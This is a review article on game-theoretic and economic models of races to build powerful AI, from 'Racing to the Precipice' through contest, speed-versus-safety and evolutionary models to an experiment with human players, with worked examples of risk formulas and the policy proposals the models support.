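# Game-theoretic and economic models of AI races after "Racing to the Precipice"

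## The 2013 model and the dispute over its information result

In an AI race, several developers (companies, laboratories or states) each try to be first to build a very powerful AI system. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. They share a worry that a careful developer may lose to a careless one because safety work takes time. If every developer expects this, all of them may take risks that each would rather avoid.

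*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, published the eight-page report, and many later models build on it.

Two terms recur in this literature. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Self-interested developers can settle into one even when an agreement would leave them all better off. Winner-take-all is the assumption that the first developer to finish gets the whole prize.

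### The race and its payoffs

Each of the model's n developers has a capability c, which is how fast it could build the AI without precautions. Each capability is drawn at random, independently of the others, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each developer then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit, so its score is c − s. The developer with the highest score always builds its AI first.

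Once a developer wins, the outcome depends only on its safety level, s. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever caused it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a developer minds losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret e = 0.4 as meaning that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Developers don't care who wins when e = 0, while at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster and the race is winner-take-all.

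The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping all of them adds 1 to a developer's score, which seldom changes who wins if μ is 10 but outweighs any difference in skill if μ is 0.1.

### Three states of knowledge

In the first case, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, knowing what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All developers then face the same problem, so in the symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one developer lowers its safety level by a small amount ε.

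- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The expected gain is therefore ε·es/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins now carry ε more risk. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance, so es/μ = 1/n. This gives

s = μ/(en), with a ceiling of 1.

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which falls to zero once μ reaches en. The number of developers affects the risk only through the loss. A developer with many rivals will probably not win, so it has less reason to care how dangerous its own win would be.

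With private information, each developer knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so strong developers take precautions and weak ones gamble. The overall risk is

1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, and

(en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, and what matters is the gap Δ between the best developer and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Such a win is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore go as high as s = Δ/e before overtaking starts to pay, and can choose full safety if the gap is larger than e. The risk is

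1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e, and

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

Take μ = 1.5 and e = 1 as an example. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What developers know | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | about 52% | about 75% |

With two developers and private information, the winner has an average capability of 1.0 and sets its safety at half its capability, so the average risk of disaster is 50%. With public information, the average gap between the developers is 0.5, which would also give a 50% risk. But safety is complete at a gap of 1, so any lead beyond that adds no safety, and this raises the average risk by almost two percentage points.

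Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as developers learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the example, nearly all the added risk comes from developers learning about themselves. Learning about rivals adds very little, and at other values it reduces the risk. With two developers, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78% under private information and 67% under public information, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues note. Public information is much riskier than private information when skill matters a great deal. With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 4, the risk is 8% under private information and 23% under public information. Under private information, the winner takes risks only if every developer is weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. The winner also takes risks under public information if the top two developers are close in capability,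 even when both are strong.

Adding developers always raises the risk, until it reaches its maximum, when capabilities are unknown or public. Under private information, adding developers can lower the risk, because only weak developers gamble and a large field will probably contain a strong one. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two developers and 4.0% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging developers to merge, since splitting them up would help only in rare conditions and only if the new teams did not know each other's capabilities.

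Their other main recommendation is to reduce enmity, by building trust or sharing technology. Bova and colleagues study one way to do this, a clause under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and each firm regards such a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. Firms then behave as if enmity were 0.625 times its old value. In the two-developer example with public information, the risk falls from about 52% to 36%, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.35. The firms gain because the lower risk of disaster more than makes up for the smaller prize. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement is the weak point, since a firm that has just won such a race may be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

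### Is information dangerous?

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, made an early objection to the model's rule that the highest score wins for certain. Under that rule, a developer just behind the leader can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety, which is nearly always worth doing. In a comment on the post, the writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, applied this to the information result. A developer that does not know its rivals' scores cannot tell how much safety it must give up to win, so from its point of view, giving up a little more raises its chance of winning gradually instead of all at once. If luck already has this effect in real races, extra knowledge may do little harm.

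Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the model itself. They keep the 2013 set-up for two states and solve the same three information cases, but a higher score now only raises the chance of winning. A developer whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a developer wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and over 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the 2013 rule returns. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a two-player model with the same kind of formula, in which technological uncertainty plays the part of low decisiveness.

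Learning a rival's capability now has two opposing effects. Developers that discover they are far apart have little to gain from cutting safety, but if they discover they are close, a small cut could decide the race. How strongly close rivals react depends on m. For two developers that know they are exactly level, the balancing argument from the no-information case still works. Cutting safety by ε adds mε/4 to the chance of winning, and each unit of that chance is worth es. The loss is ε/2. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = 2/(em), capped at 1. At e = 0.9, level rivals keep full safety while m is below about 2.2. Their safety drops to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20, whereas in the 2013 model level rivals always drop to zero.

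Under private information, the danger comes mainly from weak developers that cut corners without knowing whether any rival is close to them. Their choices respond more slowly to decisiveness, so as m falls, the public case becomes safe faster than the private one. Emery-Xu and colleagues computed both risks for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, values at which the 2013 formulas put both at about 49%. They found that private information is more dangerous when m is below 6, and public information is more dangerous when m is above 6. This threshold is specific to those values of μ and e. Near m = 0 both risks vanish, because cutting corners gives almost no advantage.

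Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm part of the 2013 result by proving that the no-information case is always at least as safe as the private-information case, so learning one's own capability never makes the race safer. This seems to have little practical use, because a real state has some idea of how to build the technology, and they treat complete self-ignorance as a lower bound on what states know. The practical choice is between secrecy and disclosure, and the blanket warning against information does not hold for that choice.

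They advise favouring disclosure early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and being warier of it in the final stages. Their example of a race that became more decisive is the race to build the atomic bomb. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the US government could accurately forecast the time remaining to a bomb. But they admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and a government would have to judge it during the race, without knowing at what point the advice reverses.

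The historical cases they offer give weaker support for the information effects. They place the space race under public information with a small gap, and the missile race of the 1950s under private information with a large gap. The model predicts high risk in both situations. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in the missile race, but in 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The model leaves out false beliefs of that size, because the developers in it know the true spread of capabilities. With one case for each combination of gap and secrecy, the examples illustrate the argument but don't test it. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

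They also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety level matters, since a losing developer may run dangerous tests of its own. Counting the loser's safety level makes the race riskier because each developer then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. With no information and e = 0.9, giving winner and loser equal weight cuts the equilibrium safety level by 45%, unless that level was capped at its maximum of 1 before the change.

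### Assumptions that later authors relaxed

Both models fix each developer's capability before the race begins. Developers cannot choose how much to invest or whether to enter, which Emery-Xu and colleagues list among the limits of their work. Models with endogenous investment let developers choose their spending.

Both also have a single prize at the end. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two developers instead divide the income from intermediate AI products over many rounds, in proportion to their speed in each round, so a developer can profit from haste long before anyone wins. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk of disaster falls only on the developer that ignored safety, not on everyone.

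The 2013 model also has each developer move only once. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objected that a laboratory may change its safety effort radically over time, especially if its leaders come to see their work as a threat to human survival. The commenter therefore doubted that knowledge of one's own capability is dangerous. Secrecy has an added drawback when developers can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at every moment and find that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

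Finally, neither model includes a government that can fine developers or limit their speed, and developers cannot sign an enforceable agreement. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing laboratories with laboratories under a common rule that requires each to devote the same fixed share of its computing power to capability research. Gan finds that the rule slows development far more than one laboratory's restraint does.

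## Who enters the race, how much they spend and what is left for safety

*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) replaces the 2013 model's fixed set of competitors with developers that choose whether to enter and how much to spend. It models the race as a contest, in which every entrant pays for its effort whether it wins or loses, and more effort raises its chance of winning. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the full range of problems people can.

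### A contest with one entrant

A developer that spends x while its rival spends y wins with probability

a·x / (b + x + y).

Here a is the highest chance of success that the developer's technology allows, and b measures how difficult the research is for that developer. Because of b, a developer's chance of success can be lower than a even with no rival. The two developers' chances usually add up to less than 1, so the race may produce no AGI. Winning is worth 1, and each unit of spending costs c.

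Naudé and Dimitri assume that each developer wants the highest possible chance of winning, provided that it does not expect to lose money. More spending always raises the chance, so a developer keeps spending until its expected winnings only just cover its costs. That happens when a·x/(b + x + y) = c·x, or

x + y = a/c − b.

They call a/c − b a developer's competition coefficient. It is the combined spending of both developers at which that developer breaks even. Each developer spends just enough to bring the total up to its own coefficient, and spends nothing if its rival already spends that much.

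If the coefficients differ, the developer with the higher one raises total spending past the point where the other starts to lose money. The other stays out, so the leader is the only one to spend, and it spends an amount equal to its coefficient. The same holds for any number of developers. If several tie for the highest coefficient, any division of spending among them that adds up to that coefficient is a Nash equilibrium.

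Suppose b = 0.2 and c = 0.4 for both developers, with a = 0.4 for the leader and 0.3 for the laggard. The coefficients are then 0.8 for the leader and 0.55 for the laggard. The leader spends 0.8 and wins with probability 0.4 × 0.8/1.0, or 32%. Its costs are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so it expects to break even. The laggard's first small amount of spending would bring in 0.3 per unit and cost 0.4 per unit.

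The result depends heavily on what developers want. A leader that maximises profit stops spending much earlier, because spending more would cost more than it adds to its expected winnings. On its own, it would spend about 0.25, which is below the laggard's break-even total of 0.55. The laggard therefore enters and, in equilibrium, spends nearly twice as much as the leader.

| What the developers maximise | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Chance of AGI |
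|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise their chance of winning | 0.80 | 0 | 32% |
| Leader maximises profit, laggard its chance | 0.19 | 0.36 | 24.5% |
| Both maximise profit | 0.24 | 0.13 | 23.8% |

In the second case the laggard is more likely to win, by 14.5% to 10%. Naudé and Dimitri analyse the first two cases. The third follows from the same formulas and shows that the single entrant results from a leader willing to spend all its expected profit, and is not a general feature of costly races.

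Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious competitors is unlikely ever to be very large, and estimate it at about half a dozen. They see this as good news because the 2013 model is usually riskier with more developers. To support the estimate, they cite US patent applications in machine learning, where Amazon, IBM and Google were far ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers in 2026, were not on that list, but the estimate has held up fairly well. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario of rivalry between AI companies, starts from the observation that "a few AGI companies" were competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

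This only weakly supports the model. Taken strictly, it predicts one entrant, or several that are exactly tied, and real companies are unlikely to have identical costs and abilities. A few unequal competitors fit the profit-maximising version better. The high cost of computing power alone could also keep the field small.

### Second prizes

Naudé and Dimitri add a second prize, worth α, because a company that fails to build AGI may still have an advanced system to sell. A developer wins only this lesser prize with probability d·x/(b + x + y), where d is at least as large as a. This raises its expected winnings per unit of success from a to a + αd, so its competition coefficient rises to (a + αd)/c − b.

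If α = 0.4 and d = 0.5 for both developers in the example, the leader's spending rises from 0.8 to 1.3, and the laggard still stays out. The leader builds AGI with probability 0.4 × 1.3/1.5, or about 34.7%, and gets only the second prize with probability 43.3%.

The working paper has a different formula for the chance of AGI, a + αd − bc, which gives 52% here. That cannot be right, because the leader's technology limits its chance to 40%. The formula adds the value of the second prize to the probability of the first (0.347 + 0.4 × 0.433 = 0.52), so what it really gives is the developer's expected winnings. The probability that follows from the paper's own assumptions is

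a·(1 − bc/(a + αd)).

The second prize still makes AGI more likely, as Naudé and Dimitri argue, but by less than three percentage points instead of twenty.

Even the direction of the effect depends on the same developer keeping the higher coefficient. Suppose the laggard is better at building the lesser system, with d = 0.6 compared with the leader's 0.4, and the second prize is worth 0.6. The laggard then has the higher coefficient and becomes the only entrant. The chance of AGI falls to about 26%, because the laggard's technology is less suited to building it.

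### Do the policies follow from the model?

In their policy discussion, Naudé and Dimitri suppose that the winner has neglected safety and that the AGI is "unfriendly", then ask how a government could make such a discovery less likely. Their model doesn't include a choice about safety, so it can show how a policy changes spending and the chance of AGI, but not whether the AGI will be safe.

A tax on the winner works in the limited sense that it reduces spending and the chance of AGI. If the government takes a share t of the prize, the competition coefficient falls to (1 − t)a/c − b. In the example, a 50% tax cuts the leader's spending from 0.8 to 0.3 and the chance of AGI from 32% to 24%. At 80%, nobody enters. If any AGI built in a race would be dangerous, the case for a tax follows directly from these results.

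Naudé and Dimitri propose a tax rate of 1 − f, where f is a government score for how friendly the AGI is, so the developer of a perfectly friendly AGI would pay nothing. But developers in the model cannot choose f. For the tax to improve safety, they must be able to raise the score at a cost they are willing to bear, and the government must be able to measure friendliness. The government must also still be able to collect the tax, which is doubtful if the AGI has already caused a catastrophe. Naudé and Dimitri also write that taxes and procurement would raise the research spending needed to compete, but in their equations a tax lowers spending.

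Intermediate prizes fit the stated aim badly because they make AGI more likely, which adds to the danger if the AGI is expected to be unfriendly. Naudé and Dimitri partly acknowledge this when they write that a second prize makes public control more urgent. They also expect the extra money to improve the quality of the research, and suggest that the higher spending may reduce the number of competitors. Neither claim follows from the model, which has no measure of quality and, except in a tie, has one entrant with or without the second prize.

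Naudé and Dimitri propose paying such prizes through public procurement. A government would buy advanced AI systems on condition that they meet safety requirements, such as built-in values, limits on autonomy or testing in a virtual world. Naudé and Dimitri also hope that procurement would coordinate developers, and they point to European Union rules under which public bodies and selected firms develop a product together. Safety requirements and coordination may be good reasons for procurement, but they are additional assumptions. The model covers only the extra revenue, which encourages racing.

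They favour combining a high tax on unfriendly AGI with public procurement of friendly AGI. In the model, a tax works like a second prize with a negative value, so the two measures would counteract each other if they applied to the same system. The combination makes sense only if a government can tell friendly systems from unfriendly ones.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a developer's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of a disaster that harms every developer, whoever caused it.

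They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers moves part of the pool from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A small example shows why, using simple illustrative formulas rather than the paper's own.

Suppose n developers have equal resources, and each puts a fraction s into speed and the rest into safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total speed. The winner's AGI causes a disaster with probability s, in which case every developer loses 1. Otherwise, the winner gets a prize of 1. Now suppose one developer raises its s by a small amount ε.

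- Its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)/(n²s). Winning instead of losing is worth 1 − s to it, which is the prize times the chance that the AGI works. The cost of a disaster drops out because it is the same whoever wins.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins now carry ε more risk. A disaster costs it both the prize and the damage, so the expected loss is 2ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

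s = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

The risk of disaster is 20% with two developers, 25% with three and 29% with six. The risk here depends on how many developers share the total pool, not on the pool's size.

The risk grows with the number of developers because speeding up raises a developer's chance of winning by a larger proportion when it has more rivals. Against one equal rival, a developer that speeds up by a tenth raises its chance from 50% to about 52%, a relative increase of about one-twentieth. Against 99 equal rivals, its chance rises from 1% to almost 1.1%, a relative increase of nearly one-tenth. Its own AGI becomes more dangerous by the same amount in both cases.

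Gan calls this kind of underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism, and concentrates on measuring how large it is.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, measured by the number of developers. Each developer can expect to gain from AGI if the market is smaller than this, but if it is larger, developers race even though each expects to lose.

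In the example, each developer's expected payoff is (1 − s)/n − s, which is 0.2 with two developers, zero with three and about −0.18 with six. All six would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a developer that dropped out would face a risk of about 29% from the other five, with no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff would be about −0.29, worse than the −0.18 or so from staying in. Dziuda gives the same reason for staying in the race in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

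The critical size depends on how bad a disaster is compared with the value of winning. If each developer loses D times the prize in a disaster, the critical size in the example is 2 + 1/D. It is 12 when the loss is a tenth of the prize and 2.1 when the loss is ten times the prize. To tell whether an industry is above or below the critical size, a government would have to know how developers weigh a disaster against winning.

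This matters for policies that restrict computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size, more resources also make the AGI less likely to cause a disaster when it arrives, but above that size they make a disaster more likely.

In the example, suppose developers discount future gains and losses by 5% a year, and a single developer putting everything into speed would have about a 5% chance per year of reaching AGI. Making everyone's resources ten times larger then lowers the risk of disaster from 24% to 21% with two developers, leaves it at 25% with three, and raises it from 27% to 29% with six.

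This happens because more resources bring the end of the race closer for everyone. Two developers that both expect to gain become less desperate to win immediately, because another chance will come soon, so they can put more effort into safety. Six developers that expect to lose have the opposite incentive, because a rival's dangerous AGI is now closer and only winning the prize can compensate a developer for that risk.

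### Policies and their conditions

Merging developers lowers the risk in this model because it reverses fragmentation. Restricting resources is a sensible way to reduce the risk per AGI only above the critical size. With few developers, restricting resources delays AGI but leaves less for safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

A developer can also gain by promising to slow down, if its rivals believe the promise. In the example with two developers, suppose one binds itself to put 15% of its resources into speed instead of 20%. The other's best response is to cut its own share to about 18%, and the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. The first developer's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival's rises to 0.28. Because the rival gains more, each developer would prefer the other to make the promise first. Without a binding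 promise, the first developer would want to speed up again.

Bueno de Mesquita argues that this could explain why companies ask for regulation while they invest billions of dollars in the race. A common rule relieves each company of the pressure to match its rivals. In the model, such requests can be sincere and still serve a company's interest. But an established company might also want rules that keep out newcomers, and it is impossible to tell from the requests alone which motive a company has.

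The last proposal is a public AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed. An ordinary new competitor would make the race more dangerous, so the project has to be cautious to be useful. In the example, adding an ordinary third developer raises the risk from 20% to 25%. A public project that puts only 10% of its resources into speed leaves the risk at about 20%, although the private developers speed up slightly. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, such a project can also make private developers more careful, but it helps only in some environments.

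A smaller field is not better in every model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI systems whose safety is uncertain, and compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. Competition can cause premature release when being first brings an advantage, especially if the firms' technologies are similar. But it can also cause too little entry, because each firm would like to wait and learn from its rivals' experiments. The firms' joint profit would then be higher if more of them entered.

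## When unsafe development spreads: evolutionary models and a test with people

The models so far assume that each developer works out its own best choice. Evolutionary game theory instead assumes that developers follow simple rules of behaviour (strategies) and tend to copy whoever is earning more. In *To regulate or not*, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts use this approach to study when careless development spreads and when a regulator should try to stop it.

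### The race and the three strategies

Two developers race over a series of rounds. In each round, a developer can either follow safety precautions, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or ignore them, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first developer to complete W steps wins a prize B, and developers that finish together split it. In every round, the developers also share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds.

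Ignoring safety carries two risks. A developer that ignores it in every round has a probability r of a setback in which it alone loses everything it has earned. A developer that ignores safety half the time runs half that risk. In each round, customers may also find out about unsafe work, with probability q, and refuse the product, so the developer earns nothing from the market in that round.

The model has three strategies:

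- Always safe.
- Always unsafe.
- Conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move.

Developers from a large population, 100 in the paper's simulations, meet in random pairs. From time to time, one of them compares its average payoff per round with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βg)),

where g is how much more the other developer earns and β is how strongly success attracts imitators. At β = 0.1, for example, a developer copies another that earns 10 more per round 73% of the time.

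Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. This happens so rarely that the population has usually settled on one strategy before it happens again. The long-run outcome therefore depends on how easily a strategy can spread from one developer to the whole population. One strategy is risk-dominant against another if it is more likely to spread this way through a population using the other than the reverse. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns more against a rival equally likely to use either strategy.

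### Two thresholds in a short race

The short-race simulations use a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 steps and a market worth 4 per round. The prize is worth 100 per step, so market income and the cost of safety barely matter. The table shows what a developer earns per round from the prize alone, in units of B/W.

| Developer's strategy | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-unsafe rival |
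|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − r)s | (1 − r)s/2 |

The factor s appears because an unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds and so earns the prize over fewer rounds.

Developers earn more if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe when 1/2 is greater than (1 − r)s/2, which means

r > 1 − 1/s.

For imitation to favour safety, the payoffs in the top row must add up to more than those in the bottom row. The condition is 1/2 > 3(1 − r)s/2, or

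r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, which divide races into three zones. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, safe development is better for developers as a group and also spreads. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe development is better for them as a group and also spreads. In the dilemma zone, between the two thresholds, developers would earn more if all were safe, but imitation spreads unsafe development. The paper recommends regulation to enforce safety only in the dilemma zone.

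For example, at a risk of 0.6, each developer earns 0.5 if both are safe and 0.3 if both are unsafe. But if only one is unsafe, it earns 0.6 and the other earns nothing.

The conditional strategy doesn't help here, although similar strategies sustain cooperation in many repeated games. A conditionally safe developer is already behind by the time it sees that its rival is unsafe, and matching the rival's speed never closes the gap.

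The innovation zone depends on measuring payoffs per round. Over a whole race, two safe developers each earn B/2 from the prize, while two unsafe ones each expect (1 − r)B/2, so safety is collectively better at almost any level of risk. The case for leaving low-risk races alone therefore depends on the value of getting the prize sooner, for instance because developers can then start on the next race.

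### Long races and larger fields

If the race is a million steps long, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so the outcome depends mainly on market income. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each before setbacks. Developers as a group are therefore better off unsafe if r is below 0.5.

In such a race the dilemma can reverse, so that safe development spreads even though developers would earn more by taking risks. *To regulate or not* recommends promoting risk-taking in that situation.

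Detection is one cause of the reversal. If customers find out about unsafe work half the time, a safe developer often has the whole market to itself and earns an average of 1.8 per round against an unsafe rival. Two unsafe developers earn 1.5 each before setbacks. Imitation now favours safety at every level of risk, but when r is below 0.33, developers would still earn more if all were unsafe.

The conditional strategy is the other cause of the reversal. In a long race, a conditionally safe developer loses almost nothing by being safe in the first round against an unsafe rival, so it does about as well as that rival, and it does well against other conditionally safe developers. With no detection, imitation favours conditionally safe developers over unsafe ones once r passes 0.25, well below the collective threshold of 0.5. But the model's payoffs make the questionable assumption that a conditionally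 safe developer faces no setback risk when it responds to an unsafe rival by becoming unsafe itself. If it faces the same risk as its rival, imitation favours it only when r is above 0.5, and this part of the reversal disappears.

More competitors enlarge the dilemma zone. In a short race with N developers, the collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, but a safe developer now wins a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe too. Imitation favours safety when

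r > 1 − 1/(N·H·s),

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With five developers and s = 1.5, the risk must exceed 0.94, compared with 0.78 for two.

The dilemma zone also grows in a long race, partly because the market stays the same size while every safe developer pays the full cost of safety. With b = 4 and c = 1, four safe developers would make no profit.

### Testing the assumptions

Social welfare in this model is the developers' average payoff, which excludes customers and bystanders. This exclusion matters most for the advice to leave low-risk races alone. If outsiders lose nine times as much as the developer in each setback, counting their losses lowers the collective threshold from 0.33 to 0.033 when s = 1.5. The imitation threshold stays at 0.78 because developers still copy whoever earns most. Nearly all of the innovation zone then becomes part of the dilemma zone.

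An appendix to *To regulate or not* considers setbacks that also cause a safe rival to lose some or all of its payoff. This changes neither threshold for a short race. But the result only partly answers the objection that disasters spread, because in this model a safe developer facing an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. The appendix does not cover disasters in which a developer loses more than it earns from the race, or those that harm outsiders.

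In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) defend the emphasis on private risk. They argue that many of the most severe dangers of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, whereas nuclear powers are less exposed to accidents with their own weapons. Even if they are right, users' losses belong in a measure of social welfare. Han, Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that existing models neglect users, whose trust could affect the pace of a race, and focus too much on winner-take-all competition.

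The model also assumes that a safe developer gets no prize if its unsafe rival leads and then suffers a setback, although the safe developer could presumably carry on and finish. This may understate the reward for safety. Suppose instead that setbacks occur independently and that a surviving developer takes the whole prize if its rival fails. A safe developer then earns r against an unsafe one instead of nothing, and two unsafe developers earn (1 − r²)s/2 each. With s = 1.5, the collective threshold rises to 0.58 and the imitation threshold falls to 0.59, so the dilemma zone almost vanishes. Whether a real race has such a zone may therefore depend on whether anyone can still collect the prize after the leader fails.

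Stafford and Trager (2022) object in *The IAEA Solution* that the evolutionary method leaves out developers' strategic choices and assumes that natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. The objection about selection is only partly fair, since in the dilemma zone selection weeds out the safe developers instead. The objection about strategy is stronger, because developers can imitate success only if they have seen earlier races end, and a race to build the first transformative AI may happen only once.

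Foresight also changes the results. Suppose developers choose between always safe and always unsafe, again with s = 1.5. If each expects the other to be safe, neither gains by switching once r exceeds 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, developers that trust each other could therefore stay safe without penalties. But both being unsafe is also a Nash equilibrium for any r below 1, because a developer that became safe alone would lose the prize. Developers could be stuck in this equilibrium even in the compliance zone, where regulation is unnecessary according to the paper.

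The model is also limited because it includes only three strategies. None of them lets a developer ignore safety in just a few of the 100 rounds, which would be enough to beat a safe rival while running a small fraction of the risk.

### Sanctions, promises and networks

Later papers from the same group add ways to influence the race. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), safe developers can slow down unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones, but they lose some of their own speed by doing so. In the dilemma zone, sanctions usually reduce unsafe development more than rewards do. However, sanctions that slow rivals a lot and take little speed from the developer imposing them also suppress unsafe development in the innovation zone, where developers benefit from it. Rewards do not have this side effect.

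A regulator could avoid the problem by measuring the risk first, but reliable data may arrive too late. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that promise to be safe and then break the promise. Developers may refuse to promise, but this gives them no lead over those that wanted an agreement, because those developers then drop their own precautions. In the simulations, the scheme reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone without suppressing it in the innovation zone. It works only if someone can detect broken promises and punish them effectively. When punishment is weak, some developers promise safety and cheat.

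*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* varies which developers compete with each other. Arranging developers on a grid, so that each competes only with its neighbours, makes almost no difference. In networks where a few developers have far more connections than the rest, unsafe development becomes less common and the short-race dilemma zone shrinks but does not disappear.

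### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of the race online. Each participant ran a fictional company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe move advanced the company one step, while an unsafe move advanced it one and a half steps and earned more that round.

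The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split it. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. A player's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

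Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but unsafe moves made up about 56% of choices in both groups. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but found no significant relationship.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after the early results differed from their model's predictions. Participants in that group chose the unsafe move 64% of the time. The comparison with the other groups is hard to interpret because 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other personal characteristics, neither higher-risk group differs significantly from the 10% group.

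The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk had so little effect. A single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe. It raises a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 102 when the maximum risk is 60%, and to about 97 when the maximum is 90%. Raising the maximum therefore hardly reduces the incentive to take a small lead.

Fernández Domingos and Han then ran regressions to look for other patterns, using 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The most consistent predictor of unsafe play was a rival's unsafe move. When the race was about level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The link was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being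 more unsafe than others throughout.

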